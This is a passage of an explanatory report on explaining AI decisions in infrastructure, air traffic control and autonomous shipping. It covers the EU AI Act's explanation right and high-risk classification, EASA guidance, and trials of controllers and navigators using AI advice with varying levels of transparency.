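Security may be another reason, since a detailed account of how a controller reacts could help someone attack it. But Article 86 already allows EU or national law to restrict the right. Legislators could have used such restrictions to keep sensitive details secret while still letting residents learn, for example, that a faulty sensor had closed the valve.

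Two rules outside Europe also focus on decisions about individuals, so neither would help the resident with the closed valve. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons for the refusal, whether or not the lender used AI. This is stricter than Article 86 in one respect, because "specific reasons" must be more precise than "main elements". Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why many automated decisions about them were made.

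### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The example assumed that the controller was high-risk, but many controllers will not be. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance website, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

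McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists the draft's three conditions for a system to be high-risk. The system must be a safety component, its use must concern the running of one of the listed services, and its deployer must be designated by its government as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one town but not in another. The draft classifies an AI pressure sensor in a water-monitoring system and a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. It excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency, such as one that forecasts electricity demand while separate equipment keeps the grid safe.

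The pump controller from the first section, which lowered the pressure to save electricity, would probably fall outside the rules. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 would then not apply either, so the control-room operator would lose out as well as the resident. The 2026 amendment supports this reading, since the European Parliament and Council write in explaining it that a system has a safety function if its purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe their products as energy savers.

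However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, interprets the amended Act as still covering systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. On that reading, a controller that can leave a fire hydrant without pressure might well be covered, regardless of how it is marketed. The final guidelines should settle this.

### Cars, aircraft and ships

Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, so it does not cover AI in regulated products. For some of these products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Act's other high-risk duties will apply directly from August 2028. Most of the Act does not apply directly to a second group, which includes motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment. Instead, the Act amends the laws for those sectors. Its full title, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),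 lists these laws by number.

For aviation, the amendments tell the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules. In this case the European Parliament and Council explain why, citing the technical and regulatory peculiarities of civil aviation and their wish not to interfere with the authorities that already certify aircraft. That seems sensible, since aviation regulators know far more about aircraft than a general AI regulator would.

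In July 2026, the legislators moved machinery into this second group as well, to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now write equivalents of certain AI Act requirements into machinery law by August 2028. These include logging, information for deployers, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, but not the duty to notify affected people or the right to an explanation. The operator of an AI-controlled crane should therefore end up with roughly the protection the AI Act would have given, but the new rules would not entitle someone living next to the building site to notice or an explanation.

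If a car like Uber's killed a pedestrian in Europe in 2029, the AI Act would not entitle the family to an explanation either. They would depend on the police, accident investigators and product liability law. The road traffic category in point 2 of Annex III covers equipment such as traffic lights rather than cars, and Article 86 excludes that equipment too.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

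Some philosophers think that nobody is owed an explanation of a well-tested system's decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out their arguments and replies to them. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without knowing how the system arrived at it. London points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it would leave some patients undiagnosed. Krishnan adds that testers can look for discrimination without an explainable model, by comparing results between groups.

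There is a strong case for putting reliability ahead of explanation. A resident would surely prefer a controller that wrongly cuts off her water once in fifty years, for reasons nobody can discover, to one that does so every winter and explains each decision clearly.

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that results are what count, but replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI system was right 86% of the time, but participants scored 55.5% without its help and 53.9% with it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, because they made less effort.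 This resembles the complacency that the NTSB saw in Vasquez.

The training that Article 26 requires may not fix this. Buijsman also describes an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a business problem that it handled badly. Compared with consultants who worked without GPT-4, those who used it without training did 16% worse, and those who used it after a short training session did 29% worse.

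These studies show that test scores are not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that in several experiments, giving people feature scores or counterfactuals, both post-hoc methods described earlier, improved their decisions little or not at all. He answers that the participants also became no better at predicting what the system would do, so these methods had failed to explain it. That may be right, although it comes close to saying that any explanation that doesn't help was never a real one. He has better evidence from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the AI system's answers easier to check. Participants in those studies relied less on wrong answers and did better overall.

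His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. A claimant may agree with every fact in the file and still think the system drew the wrong conclusion from them, but she will find it hard to argue against reasoning that nobody has disclosed. Test results can't replace that disclosure, because even if the system is right 95% of the time, she doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%. The engineer has a similar problem when the valves close for no good reason twice in a month, since an error rate doesn't identify the faulty sensor.

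Buijsman wants someone to be able to explain the final decision, so he would avoid arrangements in which a human merely checks the machine's answer. In a benefits office, for example, software could gather the evidence, and a caseworker could decide and give her own reasons. Buijsman does not conclude that high-risk decisions need explainable models. He concedes that his argument from results gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results once people are using it.

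The water controller is harder to fit into this scheme because it closes the valves before anyone has time to decide. The case for relying on testing is strongest here, since an explanation could not have changed what happened that morning. But the resident asks afterwards, when the company has had time to read its logs, and a short answer about a faulty sensor would take very little effort.

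## Advice from AI in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers who get advice from software make the decision themselves and have a little time to do it, whereas an automatic valve shuts before anyone can decide whether it should. Controllers watch aircraft on a radar screen and keep them apart, typically by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. When two aircraft are on course to break both limits at once, controllers call it a conflict. They solve it by telling a pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed.

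Today's tools mostly point out conflicts and leave the solution to the controller. Researchers have built AI systems that also propose solutions, and have tried several ways of explaining those solutions to professional controllers. The third parties are passengers, who have no say in whether a controller uses such software and depend on the controller to notice bad advice.

### What the aviation regulator wants explained

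The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts Europe's aviation safety rules. In March 2024 it published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, which describes what companies will probably have to show to get a system approved. The paper sorts AI systems into levels according to who decides and who acts. EASA uses "end user" to mean the operator, such as a controller, pilot or maintenance engineer.

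| Level | Who decides and acts | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The operator, with better information | Nothing beyond what existing display rules require |
| 1B | The operator, with help in choosing what to do | Enough to use the system's output in a decision |
| 2A | The system can handle tasks agreed in advance, and the operator can always override it | What the system has decided or done |
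| 2B | Operator and system pursue a shared goal and divide the work as they go | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | The system, with an operator who can step in | Enough to know when to step in |
| 3B | The system alone | Nothing, because there is no operator |

EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A, though a system that only suggests a turn and waits for approval is arguably closer to 1B. At both levels, the operator remains accountable for the operation. EASA leaves accountability at Level 3 to later guidance.

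EASA says that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed account of a system's inner workings, while operators need explanations they can use as they work. Its list of people who need explanations does not include passengers or people on the ground, so at Level 3B, nobody involved in the flight gets an explanation during it.

EASA wants investigators to have recordings that start automatically and show the system's inputs and outputs in order. The recordings should also show when cooperation between the operator and the system broke down, which might require images of the operator's workstation. A system on board an aircraft needs memory that survives a crash, and the company must supply the tools to read it. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB had to rely on Uber to play back the car's data.

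EASA first asks that explanations for operators be clear and relevant. It considers an explanation relevant if the operator can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Such an explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, or a trade-off it made between cost and risk.

The right level of detail in an explanation depends on the operator's experience, how much they trust the system and how urgent the situation is. A long explanation takes attention that a busy controller can't spare, but a very short one may not be enough for them to understand the advice. EASA therefore wants operators to be able to ask for more detail.

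Operators can receive some of the explanation in training, which helps them interpret the system later. During work, the system should explain an action before taking it if the action will affect the operation. EASA's example is lowering an aircraft's undercarriage, which changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation, and the system can explain afterwards.

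EASA also wants explanations to be valid, a requirement it states in a single sentence. This is the closest it comes to requiring that an operator's explanation be faithful to what the system did. EASA suggests how a company might meet the requirements on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not the one on validity.

### From concept paper to rules

None of this is binding yet. EASA took its first formal step towards rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. On its page for the proposal, EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment, so the consultation ran until about February 2026.

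EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA says in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade-press article, that it will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Until then, a company building a tool for controllers has no AI-specific rule to comply with. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, but did not mention a second proposal or the outcome of the consultation.

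EASA has drafted a third issue of its concept paper. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft was open for comment until 12 August and adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The 2024 issue did not cover reinforcement learning, which was used in two of the three air traffic control trials described below. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, reports that the draft still separates explanations for operators from explanations for engineers and investigators.

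The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Keeping people as the only decision-makers would rule out Level 3 and much of Level 2. The objection to black boxes depends on users needing to follow how the systems work, which the trials give some reason to doubt.

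### The MAHALO trial

SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, paid for three trials of AI advice with explanations. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) describes the most tightly controlled, the 2022 MAHALO trial. Thirty-four Italian and Swedish controllers took part, but two were excluded because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian controllers averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish controllers more than 16.

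Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts without help so that the researchers could record how they preferred to solve them. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work, spotted conflicts and proposed a turn for one of the aircraft. They could accept or alter the turn, and in Sweden they could also reject it. The simulation then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to what they would have done, and whether they understood why the system had suggested it.

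The researchers prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice imitated the way that particular controller had solved the same conflict before.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' habits. It used a formula that treats aircraft like electric charges, which repel one another while the destination attracts them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted how far apart the system aimed to keep the aircraft and how early it acted, so as to avoid conflicts with as little detour as possible.

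They also prepared three displays. The plain display showed the proposed heading as a line. The diagram display added a picture of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close together. The text display added a written explanation to the line and diagram, including how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest point. Each controller completed 18 runs, seeing every kind of advice on every display for two different conflicts.

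Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. But the choice of display had no significant main effect, and responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. In one Italian scenario, however, agreement with the group advice rose as the display became fuller, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

The kind of advice mattered more, but its effect was inconsistent. For one conflict in Italy, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice. With the plain display, they also rated it as more similar to their own way of working than the advice modelled on them. For one conflict in Sweden, controllers agreed least with the optimised advice.

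Part of the reason is that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had wanted to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but 36 conflicts were too few, so they inferred each controller's preferences from patterns in six attempts at each conflict. Across those six attempts, most controllers were inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, which direction they turned it, or how much distance they left between aircraft.

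The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario and was meant to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, it came after more than 90 seconds and was meant to keep them over 10 nautical miles apart, about twice the usual minimum. These differences probably help explain why controllers in the two countries reacted differently.

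### Why the fuller displays did not help

Westin and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose a controller likes to keep aircraft 10 miles apart. On the plain display, she sees a line turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right and accepts it because it looks reasonable. On the text display, she also reads that the aircraft will pass 6.6 miles apart. That is safe but closer than she likes, so she adjusts the turn. The extra information has worked as it should and made her less likely to accept the advice.

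To explore this, the researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups. The "closer" group usually left a separation near the one the optimised advice aimed for, and the "farther" group did not. If the explanation is right, a fuller display should make little difference to the closer group, or even please them, but put off the farther group.

The results were mostly as expected. For one of the Italian conflicts, with the text display, the median change to the planned separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the farther group. For the same conflict in Sweden, the medians were 1.05 miles and 3.24 miles. The closer group in Italy also accepted the advice more readily, and the closer group in Sweden agreed with it more.

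In the other Italian conflict, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice significantly more than the closer group did when the display was plain. With the text display, the closer group agreed more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some controllers seem to have agreed with advice they would have changed if they had known what it was meant to achieve.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers decided to split the controllers into groups after noticing a pattern in their preferences, and each group had only seven or nine people. In one case, one group differed from the advice by less than 1.0 mile and the other by more than 1.1. The two groups were compared on seven measures, for three displays and two conflicts in each of two countries, which makes 84 comparisons. About four would look significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report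 11, most of them in the expected direction, so there is probably a real effect, but any single result could be due to chance.

An alternative explanation is that the extra detail hindered controllers. If so, they should have taken longer to respond or reported a heavier workload when they saw more detail. The researchers measured both and found no significant main effect of the display on either.

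Explanations also had little room to improve controllers' understanding. In Sweden, when controllers saw personal advice on the plain display, the middle half of their ratings for understanding it fell between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Someone who has been giving such instructions for 16 years needs little help understanding a 15-degree turn to avoid another aircraft. An explanation might be more useful for advice that looks wrong at first but turns out to be right, but the trial had few obvious examples of that.

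### The TAPAS and ARTIMATION trials

In two other trials, participants wanted explanations even less, at least when time was short. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes the TAPAS project, which tested AI on two jobs with very different deadlines. One was flow management, where staff plan the day before to stop too many flights from entering the same airspace at once. The other was conflict resolution, where the system looked only 10 minutes ahead. Spanish operational staff spent three days on each.

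For flow management, a neural network decided how long to delay each flight on the ground. It simulated the coming day in 10-minute steps and could add up to 10 minutes of delay to a flight at each step. Valle and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate the network and showed users the tree's reasons for and against delaying a particular flight. This post-hoc explanation is faithful only where the tree and the network decide for the same reasons. They do not report how often the tree's decisions matched the network's.

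The flow managers found the explanations appropriate but too detailed and sometimes obscure. They did not need to know how the system had reached its answer at every step, though they thought this could be useful in training and certification. They preferred a summary of how a plan would affect each sector of airspace, with the option to trace the effects down to individual flights. They also wanted to be sure that the system did not favour particular airlines or countries.

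A flow manager may not need to know why one flight waits 40 minutes and another leaves on time, but a third party, such as the airline whose flight is delayed, might well ask. If designers keep only the explanations that operators find helpful, they may discard ones that third parties need.

The flow managers already relied on a black box called CASA, which allocates delays automatically for Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Its users can't see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the problem. They said much the same about the new system and thought they could come to trust it by using it.

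For conflict resolution, the researchers left out any explanation of how the AI made its decisions. The screen listed the aircraft involved, the time until the conflict, how close the aircraft would come and how severe the conflict was, followed by a ranked list of possible instructions. Most controllers said the main facts and a single best solution would be enough, as long as they could call up others. They felt that further explanation would add little to what they already understood from experience, since they often had very little time to solve a conflict.

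Controllers tended to accept advice they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. This could be good judgement, since there is often more than one safe way to separate two aircraft, or the start of a habit of going along with the system. Valle and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they relied on questionnaires, observation and discussions.

For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, part of the ARTIMATION project, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students close to finishing their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts with many possible sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It favoured solutions with short conflicts or none, short routes and few turns.

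Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, then had 30 to 60 seconds to study the advice before drawing the solution they would use. They saw the advice in one of three forms. The "black box" showed only the recommended paths and instructions. The heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would conflict. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last moment when the controller could still act.

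Participants found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard. In the discussions afterwards, all 11 experts and six of the 10 students preferred it. Extra explanation did not make participants feel that they better understood how the advice had come about. On a five-point scale, experts rated this understanding at 4.0 for the black box, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, while students rated it at 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7.

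The experts said the black box was quicker to read. Some participants complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard could take so much attention that a controller would miss other traffic. Familiarity probably helped the black box too, because it looked most like the tools the experts already used, and a two-hour session is not long enough to get comfortable with a new one.

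Hurter and colleagues recommend against giving explanations when a controller has to decide very quickly, and suggest using them in training or after an incident instead. They nonetheless conclude that explainability plays a pivotal role in encouraging people to accept AI tools. The results don't support that, since the display with the least explanation was the most accepted. The project's planned successor, TRUSTY, deals with remote digital towers, from which controllers manage an airport without being there.

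### Acceptance and understanding

All three projects treated increasing people's acceptance of advice as a goal of explanation. Westin and colleagues came to reject that goal. They argue that transparency should make people more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice, so it should aim to help them understand the advice well enough to decide for themselves.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 sound and 10 that would lead to trouble. With a plain display, controllers accept 86 of the sound pieces and 8 of the bad ones, or 94% overall. With a better display, they accept the same 86 sound pieces but only 2 of the bad ones, or 88% overall. A company that judged its displays by acceptance rate would choose the plain one, and would give an even higher rating to a display that persuaded controllers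 to accept all 100.

MAHALO does not quite demonstrate this. The optimised advice aimed for distances well above the usual minimum, and the researchers did not include any deliberately wrong advice. When controllers in the farther group changed the advice, they may have been making the situation safer, or just more to their taste. Westin and colleagues reply that the optimal solution in this job depends partly on the controller, because they have to handle whatever happens next. One participant in ARTIMATION similarly said he would be reluctant to accept a solution that was not his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong.

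The students' responses in ARTIMATION are another reason to be wary of acceptance ratings. Students trusted the advice significantly more than the experts did and found all three displays more acceptable. In the discussions, experts tended to treat their own solution as the standard the system had to improve on, while students gave the system's solution equal weight. Students also began to doubt themselves more often than experts did when the advice differed from their own plan. Their greater acceptance may mean that they were open to new tools or that they were less able to tell when the advice was poor, and an acceptance questionnaire does not distinguish between the two.

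Acceptance still matters. A tool that controllers switch off helps nobody, and EASA warns that poor interaction can lead people to switch tools off. Disputing a tool's advice also takes time when two aircraft are getting closer. But acceptance is a poor test of whether a tool helps people make good decisions, and should be checked once the tool is known to do so.

In its guidance, EASA lists building trust first among the reasons operators need explanations, but it also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the operator trust the system more. Its definition of relevance favours understanding over trust. By that definition, the text display in MAHALO seems to have worked, because it gave controllers a number they could use to judge the advice, and some decided they wanted a different number.

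In both MAHALO and ARTIMATION, participants rated their own understanding, but people can feel that they understand something when they don't. A better trial, though more work, would mix faulty advice in with the good and measure how often controllers caught it, how often they mistakenly rejected sound advice, and how long they took. The easy-to-check explanations that Buijsman describes would be good ones to test this way.

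TAPAS came closest to such a test. In some runs, the researchers made the system malfunction while it was solving conflicts on its own, and the controller noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues expected this from well-trained controllers and did not compare different displays, so the result is weak evidence about whether explanations helped.

The controllers in TAPAS also complained that advice should take account of basic facts, such as an aircraft's maximum altitude or that a flight is about to descend. These complaints would be good material for a future trial. Suppose the system recommends climbing an aircraft that is already near its ceiling. A short note that the system has not checked the ceiling might help the controller notice the mistake, but a bar showing the severity of the conflict won't, and neither will the expected separation. Designers can write such a note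 only if they know which mistakes the system tends to make.

One way to avoid the problem would be to recommend solutions that controllers would have chosen anyway. Westin and colleagues favour personalised systems partly for this reason, and suggest that such systems may need less transparency. An earlier experiment they describe, called MUFASA, gives some support for personalisation. Sixteen controllers unknowingly received their own earlier solutions as advice, and they accepted this advice more often and responded to it faster than other advice.

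But a system that imitates a controller will also imitate their bad habits, which are the mistakes they are least likely to spot. Personalisation raises acceptance without giving the controller any new way to tell good advice from bad. Letting each controller set a preferred separation, which Westin and colleagues also suggest, seems safer because the controller would at least know what they had chosen. EASA's proposal would limit more ambitious forms of personalisation. The agency told Halldale that it does not intend to let systems in certified environments keep learning while in use, so a model of a controller's habits would have to learn offline and go through a documented update.

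None of the trials lasted long enough to show how controllers behave once they are used to the tool. Participants were alert, knew that researchers were watching, and had years of practice or recent training in solving conflicts themselves. Participants in both TAPAS and ARTIMATION worried that controllers who mainly monitor a system would lose their skills. Some in ARTIMATION added that once people trust the tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking them. Vasquez had made dozens of uneventful trips before the crash in Tempe. A controller might see thousands of sound suggestions before a bad one, and under EASA's scheme she would still be accountable for accepting the bad one.

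## Ships that avoid collisions by themselves

Most controllers in the air traffic trials had little use for an explanation when time was short. Navigators on ships usually have more time. Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots, and a ferry four nautical miles ahead and four to the right is heading west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in 20 minutes. But large ships respond slowly to the rudder, so the navigator has to decide what to do well before then.

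Under the international collision regulations, which sailors call COLREGs, when two ships cross, the ship with the other on its right must give way, normally by passing behind, while the other holds its course and speed. The cargo ship therefore has to give way to the ferry. If it turned 30 degrees to either side now, the ships would stay about 1.5 miles apart, but a left turn would break the rules by taking it across the ferry's bow.

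On most ships, a navigator on the bridge decides how to avoid a collision, using radar and electronic charts. On an autonomous ship, a collision-avoidance system would decide, supervised by a person on board or in a control centre ashore. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) expect such systems to need supervision for the foreseeable future. In their setup, the system alerts the supervisor and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor either approves it or takes control.

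### What the supervisor's screen should show

Mica Endsley's widely used definition divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Here, the supervisor has to notice the ferry, understand that the ships will collide unless hers gives way, and predict where both will be after a turn. She may do all three and still not know whether the system has detected the ferry.

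Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the ship-certification company DNV, worked with colleagues to find out what information would tell her. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the team analysed the collision regulations, observed navigators at work and conducted interviews, with 11 navigators taking part in all. The slides for a talk by van de Merwe (2023), *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, show that the team then broke collision avoidance down into goals, decisions and tasks, and listed the information each one requires. They did this both for navigators who steer the ship and for people who only supervise.

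The team still had to decide how much of the list to show at once. Showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, but a single item might not explain the manoeuvre. The team therefore sorted the information into four layers, one for each step the system takes: detecting objects, assessing the risk, planning an action and carrying it out.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, illustrate the displays with a head-on encounter. For the ferry, the layers might look like this:

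| Layer | What the screen shows | What the supervisor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | A marker and ship type for the ferry and everything else in range, and the state of the sensors | Whether the system has missed or misidentified anything |
| Risk picture | The ferry in red as a crossing ship on a collision course, other relevant ships in orange, and where the cargo ship has room to turn | Whether the system has understood the danger |
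| Planned actions | "GW" for "give way", and a line showing the turn to the right and the next 18 minutes of the route | Whether the manoeuvre is safe and follows the rules |
| Action execution | The current course and speed | Whether the ship is carrying out the plan |

Van de Merwe and colleagues recommend starting the explanation with the planned action, because supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision. Supervisors who want to know more can work backwards through the risk picture to the detected objects.

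That order suits a busy supervisor, but the plan alone could look convincing even when the system has made a serious mistake. If the system had not detected a small fishing boat behind the ferry, for example, the planned turn would still look correct. The supervisor could discover the mistake only by comparing the detected objects with the radar picture or a camera image.

### Better understanding, but more slowly

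To prepare for an experiment, the team created 70 simulated traffic situations and had independent navigators check them for realism. The ship could turn in any direction in the simpler situations, while a buoy or another vessel ruled out some manoeuvres in the complex ones. The ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other vessel, and the team left out bad weather and technical failures.

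In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. They also used four levels of transparency to vary how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

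Navigators had better situation awareness when the system showed them more information, and their mental workload did not increase. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the screen also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness and increased both workload and the time needed to understand the system. Transparency cancelled out one of these effects, because navigators who were shown more could comprehend the system's reasoning even in complex traffic.

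The last result may help explain why air traffic controllers, who were mostly judging routine manoeuvres, gained so little from similar information. If a ship slows down instead of turning, because there is a buoy to its right and another vessel to its left, the reason may be harder to guess.

The experiment tested the navigators' understanding, not whether they would have prevented a collision. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since people who can see a system's reasoning should be better at describing it. Still, the navigators could have ignored the extra information or found it confusing, and on the whole they did not.

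The delay matters more for some ships than others. At 12 knots, the cargo ship covers about 185 metres in half a minute, which matters little when the ferry is still 20 minutes away. The 8-metre boat that Jose and colleagues simulated can reach 34 knots, and at that speed it would cover about half a kilometre in the same time. Someone ashore watching several ships might have to spend that half-minute on each. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when using such displays in time-critical work.

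### Why a confidence score did not help

A supervisor who understands the system still has to decide whether to follow it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied that decision with a simplified computer task in which participants steered one ship away from another. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right and was wrong in 4 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

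In an earlier experiment with the same kind of aid, participants followed only 71% of its advice, although about 87% of it was correct. They had learned to turn right and pass behind the other ship, so they accepted 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. This caution made them less safe, since the ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants followed the aid.

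In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) showed people a confidence score based on how difficult each problem was, hoping it would help them follow the aid more appropriately. The score neither increased compliance nor made the manoeuvres safer. In their 2025 analysis, they found that people trusted and followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more mistakes.

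A low score is a reason to reject advice only if the person can do better alone. If the aid is 60% confident in a left turn, a navigator who would choose correctly 90% of the time should ignore it, but one who would be right 50% of the time should still follow it. In this task, problems were hard when the ships were heading almost straight at each other, which made the better direction difficult for a person to see too. Participants also couldn't use the score to check anything specific, such as how far apart the ships would pass after each turn.

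Pharmer and colleagues had more success with an explanation given before the task. They told 72 psychology students that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the collision regulations. The students followed its advice more often and performed better than participants in the earlier experiment. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take the regulations into account. The students may have been more willing to follow it because it agreed with the rules they had just learned, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

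These results are compatible with van de Merwe's. The 34 navigators saw what the system had detected and what it planned to do, and the researchers measured how well they understood it. Pharmer and colleagues gave people a single number and measured whether they followed the advice. A display could easily help people understand a system without getting them to follow its advice. Transparency also doesn't always slow people down. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency made people working with automation considerably more accurate and somewhat faster.

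In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) ran ship-simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. They tested transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations, and measured situation awareness with a standard technique that pauses the simulation to ask participants about the situation. Awareness did not improve at every level, and participants tended towards passive decision-making.

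Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, the third level of awareness. That makes sense, because a supervisor who has to approve a turn wants to see where it will lead. But the projection depends on the system's assumptions about what is nearby and how it will move. If the system has missed the fishing boat, its simulation will show a clear route, and a passive supervisor will probably approve it. An experiment in which navigators only interpret a display would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

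### Why this turn and not another

The layers show what a system plans and what it has taken into account, but the supervisor must still work out why it rejected the alternatives. Jose and colleagues therefore tested contrastive explanations, which explain why the system chose one manoeuvre over another.

Their system starts with a set of possible changes to the ship's course and speed. It predicts the result of each, scores it for several kinds of cost, adds up the scores and chooses the lowest total. With three of these costs and invented numbers, the ferry encounter might look like this:

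| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | Breaking the rules | Leaving the planned route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Turn left | 10 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Turn right | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |

The system turns right. To explain why, the software compares that choice with an alternative and finds the penalty that turning right reduces most. The largest reduction is 90 points for collision risk when the alternative is holding course, and 20 points for breaking the rules when it is turning left. Points mean little to a sailor, so the software writes a short sentence in familiar terms, such as the distance at which the ships will pass or the number of the relevant rule.

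Software produces this explanation after the system has chosen, but it uses the same costs that determined the choice. Few explanations of neural networks are faithful in this important respect. The explanation deliberately gives only the biggest difference, and it can't reveal that the system has the ferry's position wrong. The researchers avoided that problem by assuming that the system knew exactly where every ship was.

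Four experienced officers were shown the explanations while they watched four simulated encounters, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre in each. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they contained enough information for a decision. They also reported that the explanations made it harder to react quickly. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first, simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

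The evidence is limited because only four officers took part, and they could pause and rewind the video, which nobody can do at sea. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. They suggest providing explanations on request, which seems sensible because it would spare the supervisor extra reading in simple encounters. But a supervisor who wrongly thinks an encounter is simple won't ask for an explanation.

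### What the other ship can see

The officers accepted every proposal in the two encounters with a single vessel. In one encounter where two vessels approached head-on, three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and then make a different manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The officers wanted to know what the other crews were going to do, and the system could not provide that information, even though its explanation may have been accurate.

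The crews of those ships also have to work out what the autonomous ship will do. In the earlier example, the officer on the ferry is a third party who can't see the layers on the supervisor's screen, so she has to judge from the cargo ship's movement. If it makes one clear 30-degree turn to the right, she can soon tell that it is giving way. If it makes six turns of 5 degrees, she may not notice the first few. She might then turn the ferry because she thinks the cargo ship has not detected it, and her turn could put the two ships back on a collision course.

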